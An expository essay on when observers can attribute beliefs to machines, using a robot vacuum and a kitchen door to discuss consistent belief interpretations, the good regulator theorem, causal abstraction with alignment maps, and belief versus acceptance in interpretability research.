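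Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, narrowed the choice by requiring that the machine's actions also be the best ones for some goal, given the beliefs the observer assigns. In the example with two routes to the kitchen, the plain interpretation has the vacuum switch to the 9-metre detour at odds of 5:6, a probability of 0.45, where the detour becomes shorter on average. On the squared interpretation, it switches at 25:36, a probability of 0.41, when the direct route is still shorter on average, so it acts slightly irrationally. But an observer could keep the squared interpretation by supposing that the vacuum dislikes running into a shut door as much as driving an extra 1.2 metres. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a change in the assumed goal makes up for a change in the assumed belief.

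Both papers also require exact Bayesian updating. If a program caps its estimate at 0.97, the plain interpretation strictly fails, even though the program hardly differs from one that meets the requirement.

### A theorem that includes doorstops

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief more simply, without probabilities, as the set of world states that the machine has not ruled out. A set with one member means certainty, and a set of all world states means complete uncertainty.

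Suppose a machine in state x takes the action r(x), receives the sensor reading s, and moves to the state u(x, s). The observer assumes a world in which a function f takes a world state z and an action, and gives the next world state z′ and the reading. An interpretation map ψ, which assigns a set of world states ψ(x) to each x, is consistent if for every x and s

{ z′ : f(z, r(x)) = (z′, s) for some z in ψ(x) } ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

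For each world state that the machine considers possible, its action would lead to some resulting state. The machine's next belief must include every resulting state that is consistent with the reading it got. The belief may also include other states, so the machine can forget things, but it can't rule anything out without evidence.

The theorem is a new version of Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a simplified copy of the system. Their proof covered only regulators that were not unnecessarily complex. The 2025 version covers all good regulators, but it is about whether an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs.

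The observer first picks a *good set* G, which contains the combinations of machine state and world state that count as success. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that the machine and its world never leave once they are in it. If such a set exists, the machine is a good regulator. The observer can then define

ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R },

so the machine in state x "believes" that the world is in one of the states that can accompany x inside R.

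These beliefs are consistent because nothing leaves R. If y is in ψ(x), then the pair (x, y) is in R. One step later, the machine is in state u(x, s) and the world is in some state y′. That pair must also be in R, so y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)), as the condition requires. Because R lies inside G, the machine is succeeding in every world state it considers possible. The argument also works in reverse, so a machine with beliefs like these is a good regulator.

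Virgo and colleagues then apply the theorem to a doorstop. If its job is to hold the kitchen door open, R can contain every situation in which the door is open and the wedge keeps it there. The doorstop is then a good regulator that believes the door is open. But it has only one internal state, so its belief can never change. They call such an interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in. So the theorem doesn't show that every machine that does its job well has interesting beliefs. An observer also has to check whether the beliefs vary with the machine's state.

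### The same door in two vacuums

One example is a bump-and-turn vacuum with two internal states, cruising and turning, in a world where the door never moves. If an observer decides that the vacuum considers "open" possible while cruising, it must also consider "open" possible while turning, because it will eventually hit a chair and turn with the door still open. It then goes back to cruising, so the same inference holds from turning to cruising. The same reasoning applies to "shut". The observer can say that the vacuum believes the door is open, believes it is shut, or considers both possible, but the belief must be the same in both states.

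A related result in the 2021 paper covers machines with a finite number of states. If such a machine can go from any state to any other, whatever reading it gets, then each consistent interpretation assigns the same belief to all of the machine's states.

Suppose, by contrast, that a mapping vacuum has a sensor that never errs and a map entry for the door that can be "unknown", "open" or "shut". A clear reading changes "unknown" to "open", and a blocked reading changes it to "shut". An observer can assign the vacuum a different belief for each of the three entries and still meet the condition.

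Now suppose someone shuts the door while the vacuum is docked with the entry at "open". When the vacuum reaches the doorway, it gets a blocked reading. If doors never move in the assumed world, an open door could not have produced that reading, so no world state remains after the update. The left side of the condition is then the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so the condition holds whatever the vacuum does next, whether it changes the entry to "shut", keeps it at "open" or chooses at random. Virgo and colleagues call such readings *subjectively impossible* and compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction.

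This is a serious gap for studying false beliefs, because the condition doesn't constrain how the vacuum responds to the reading that reveals its mistake. A vacuum that corrects its record and one that ignores the shut door both meet the condition.

The observer could instead assume that people move doors. The vacuum could then get a blocked reading, and it must respond by allowing that the door is shut. But someone might also shut the door at any time while the vacuum is docked. If the entry stays at "open" all night, the condition requires the belief assigned to it to include "shut" as well. The entry then means "open or shut", and the vacuum was never mistaken. So whether the same memory holds a false belief or no opinion depends on the world the observer assumes.

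Beliefs built from a regulating set can't be false while the vacuum and its world stay inside that set, because the actual world state is always one the vacuum considers possible. To attribute a false belief, an observer has to assume a world that differs from the real one or study a vacuum that has left its regulating set.

Using probabilities largely solves the problem. If an open door sometimes gives a blocked reading, that reading is never impossible, and a vacuum that ignored it would fail. If doors can move, the estimate can drift overnight instead of losing all its content at once. Other repairs suggested in the 2021 paper are to leave the machine's belief undefined after an impossible reading, or to add conditions that make its next belief meaningful.

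### When almost any network fits almost any program

If a vacuum runs on a trained network, the observer has to find a map from its activations to variables such as "door shut". Causal abstraction is a theory of how to do this with interventions. One of its aims, according to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions alone don't prevent them.

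The test compares a network with a simple program that might describe it. The observer converts the network's activations into new numbers with a reversible function called an *alignment map*, and chooses some of them to represent a variable in the program. The observer then replaces those numbers with the values they take for a different input, converts everything back, and runs the rest of the network. If the network's output changes as the program's would after the same change to the variable, the swap counts as a success.

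Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every program that solves a task matches every network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that at every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it. The network must also have room for the program's steps in the right order.

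The experiments also matched a program to networks that could not do the task. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. The program checks the order of the names and picks the right one. With a nonlinear alignment map, it matched language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of its training, but an eight-layer alignment map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage. The alignment map is itself a trained network, and its training evidently produced the match.

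When the observer was restricted to linear maps, however, the match improved roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that the network stores information linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in an alignment map. Researchers who use probes never settled the same question about probe size.

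The problem is much less severe if engineers designed the vacuum's floor plan, because the documented format leaves little freedom in choosing an alignment map.

### "Door shut", "cell blocked" or "short laser return"

Even a good map's content can be put into words in more than one way. When the 16 cells across the kitchen doorway have high values, the vacuum might represent that the door is shut, that something blocks those cells, or that a laser beam aimed there will return early. On most evenings these are all true or all false, so a probe trained on ordinary runs would score the same with any of the three labels.

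Unusual situations can show whether a vacuum's stored state is about laser returns, blocked cells or a shut door. A closed glass door lets the laser through but stops the bumper, so if the vacuum marks the cells there as blocked, the state is not about laser returns. A large box in an open doorway also blocks those cells. If the vacuum stores the same values and plans the same detour for the box as for the door, it doesn't distinguish between the two, and "door shut" is too specific a description of the state.

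"Cell blocked" therefore seems the best description of a plain occupancy grid. "Door shut" would be better if the program treated blocked doorways, but not walls, as likely to clear within a few hours. Such a vacuum would come back later to try the door, and "cell blocked" alone would not explain why.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems systematically in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing or wanting that something is so. He calls this *propositional interpretability*. He challenges researchers to build a "thought logging" system that would take in a description of an AI system's algorithm, perhaps with facts about its environment, and list the system's attitudes over time. A log for the vacuum might include "18:04, believes that the kitchen doorway is clear".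 Additional logs could give the mechanism behind each attitude.

Facts about the environment are required if the log is to mention a kitchen. Suppose two vacuums of the same model have identical memories, but the same cells cover a kitchen doorway in one home and a bathroom doorway in the other. Nobody could tell from the program and memory alone which doorway either record is about.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026), a draft paper about language models, argues that researchers can't identify attitudes such as belief without observing behaviour in many different settings. One example is the difference between belief and *acceptance*, which means treating something as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A climber might believe a rope is probably sound but accept that it is unsafe, and replace it. Acceptances can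 influence what a system does, fit together and cover many subjects, so Friedman and Duede think a state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions without being a belief.

An observer can distinguish a belief from an acceptance by changing the stakes without changing the evidence, because beliefs depend on evidence while acceptances also depend on what is at stake. For example, the observer could run down the vacuum's battery, so that a wasted trip might leave it stranded, without giving it any new reading from the doorway. If that risk raises its estimate that the door is shut from 0.10 to 0.70, the record behaves like an acceptance. If the estimate stays at 0.10 and only the planner's choices become more cautious, the record behaves like a belief.

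Friedman and Duede support their case with an example from neuroscience. Some fish sense objects through electric fields they produce, and adjust their fields when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They did not realise until they watched fish catch prey that such wide signals mainly came from other fish trying to communicate, while prey produced narrow ones. They then found a mechanism that filters the narrow signals.

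This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, but a weaker one against the editing experiments with the vacuum, which already compare routes across different estimates and detours. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify the vacuum's beliefs either, since many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour. Friedman and Duede themselves accept that studying internal mechanisms can produce important results.

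### Choosing between interpretations

One proposed remedy is to prefer simple interpretations. This gives us good reason to distrust an alignment map that is as complex as the network it is supposed to explain. But the simplest interpretation of any machine is that it believes the same thing in every state, which is always consistent if the belief rules nothing out. We therefore have to weigh simplicity against what the interpretation explains. Simplicity also doesn't help us choose between the plain interpretation and the swapped one, because the swapped one is no more complicated.

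Requiring the belief to depend on the machine's state excludes the doorstop and the bump-and-turn vacuum, but not the matches with random networks, because a random network's activations also vary with its input.

A better test is whether an interpretation predicts the results of new interventions. The observer fixes the interpretation first, then tries edits and situations that were not used to choose it. Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test by training their nonlinear alignment map on one set of names and testing it on another, and the map failed on the new names.

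The same method works against the squared interpretation, which, with the extra dislike of shut doors, fits every choice the vacuum makes when the detour is 9 metres. Suppose the observer lengthens the detour to 12 metres and sets the stored number to a value that means a probability of 0.55 on the plain interpretation. On that interpretation, the direct route has an expected length of 4 + 14 × 0.55 = 11.7 metres, so the vacuum should take it. On the squared interpretation, the probability is 0.60 and the direct route is equivalent to 4 + 15.2 × 0.60 = 13.1 metres, so the vacuum should take the detour. A vacuum that minimises expected distance will drive straight to the door. A defender of the squared interpretation could adjust the dislike to fit this result, but would have to adjust it again for other detours, while the plain interpretation needs no adjustment.

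The swapped interpretation passes all of these tests if the observer also swaps the words in the description of the sensor and the goal. Only the names have changed, so the predictions about every edit stay the same. The evidence against this interpretation comes from the real hallway, where the stored number rises after the vacuum meets a shut door. Virgo and colleagues deliberately leave the real environment out of their condition so that a machine can be consistent but wrong. An observer who wants to know about this particular door has to include the environment, as Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition does.

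### How much belongs to the observer

In the 2025 paper, Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's beliefs depend as much on the observer as on the machine. The observer chooses where the machine ends and its surroundings begin, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. If a vacuum's floor plan is stored on the maker's server, an observer will find a record of the door inside the machine only if they count the server as part of it. They think there are limits to how a machine can be interpreted, though, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the machine's dynamics.

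*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) comes from the same line of research but interprets only a system's external behaviour, not its internal state. Two vacuums that always drove identically would therefore get the same interpretations, even if only one kept a floor plan between movements.

Representationalists take the opposite view, that a belief is an inner state which helps cause behaviour. They might argue that the vacuum drove to the shut door because of a number in its memory, and that it would have done so even if nobody had ever interpreted it. Someone who thinks beliefs depend on an observer's interpretation can agree that the number caused the movement but deny that this settles what the number means. A better argument for representationalism is that some interpretations keep predicting new results while others need constant revision, which would give observers who started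 with different interpretations good reason to end up with similar ones.

Observers would still have to agree on a goal. Virgo and colleagues mention some ways to reduce the observer's role, such as studying every possible goal and boundary at once, scoring the choices numerically, or giving priority to the goal of staying alive. Giving priority to survival has some appeal for animals but seems unhelpful for a vacuum, which its makers built to clean floors. That purpose is a reasonable starting point, though it is a fact about the makers, not the machine's dynamics.

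The two sides disagree most when several interpretations pass every test anyone can think of. On the observer-relative view, the vacuum then has no single belief, while a representationalist can hold that it has one but nobody can tell which. For example, "something blocks the doorway" and "there is no way through here" predict the same routes, and someone correcting the vacuum would edit the same cells under either interpretation.
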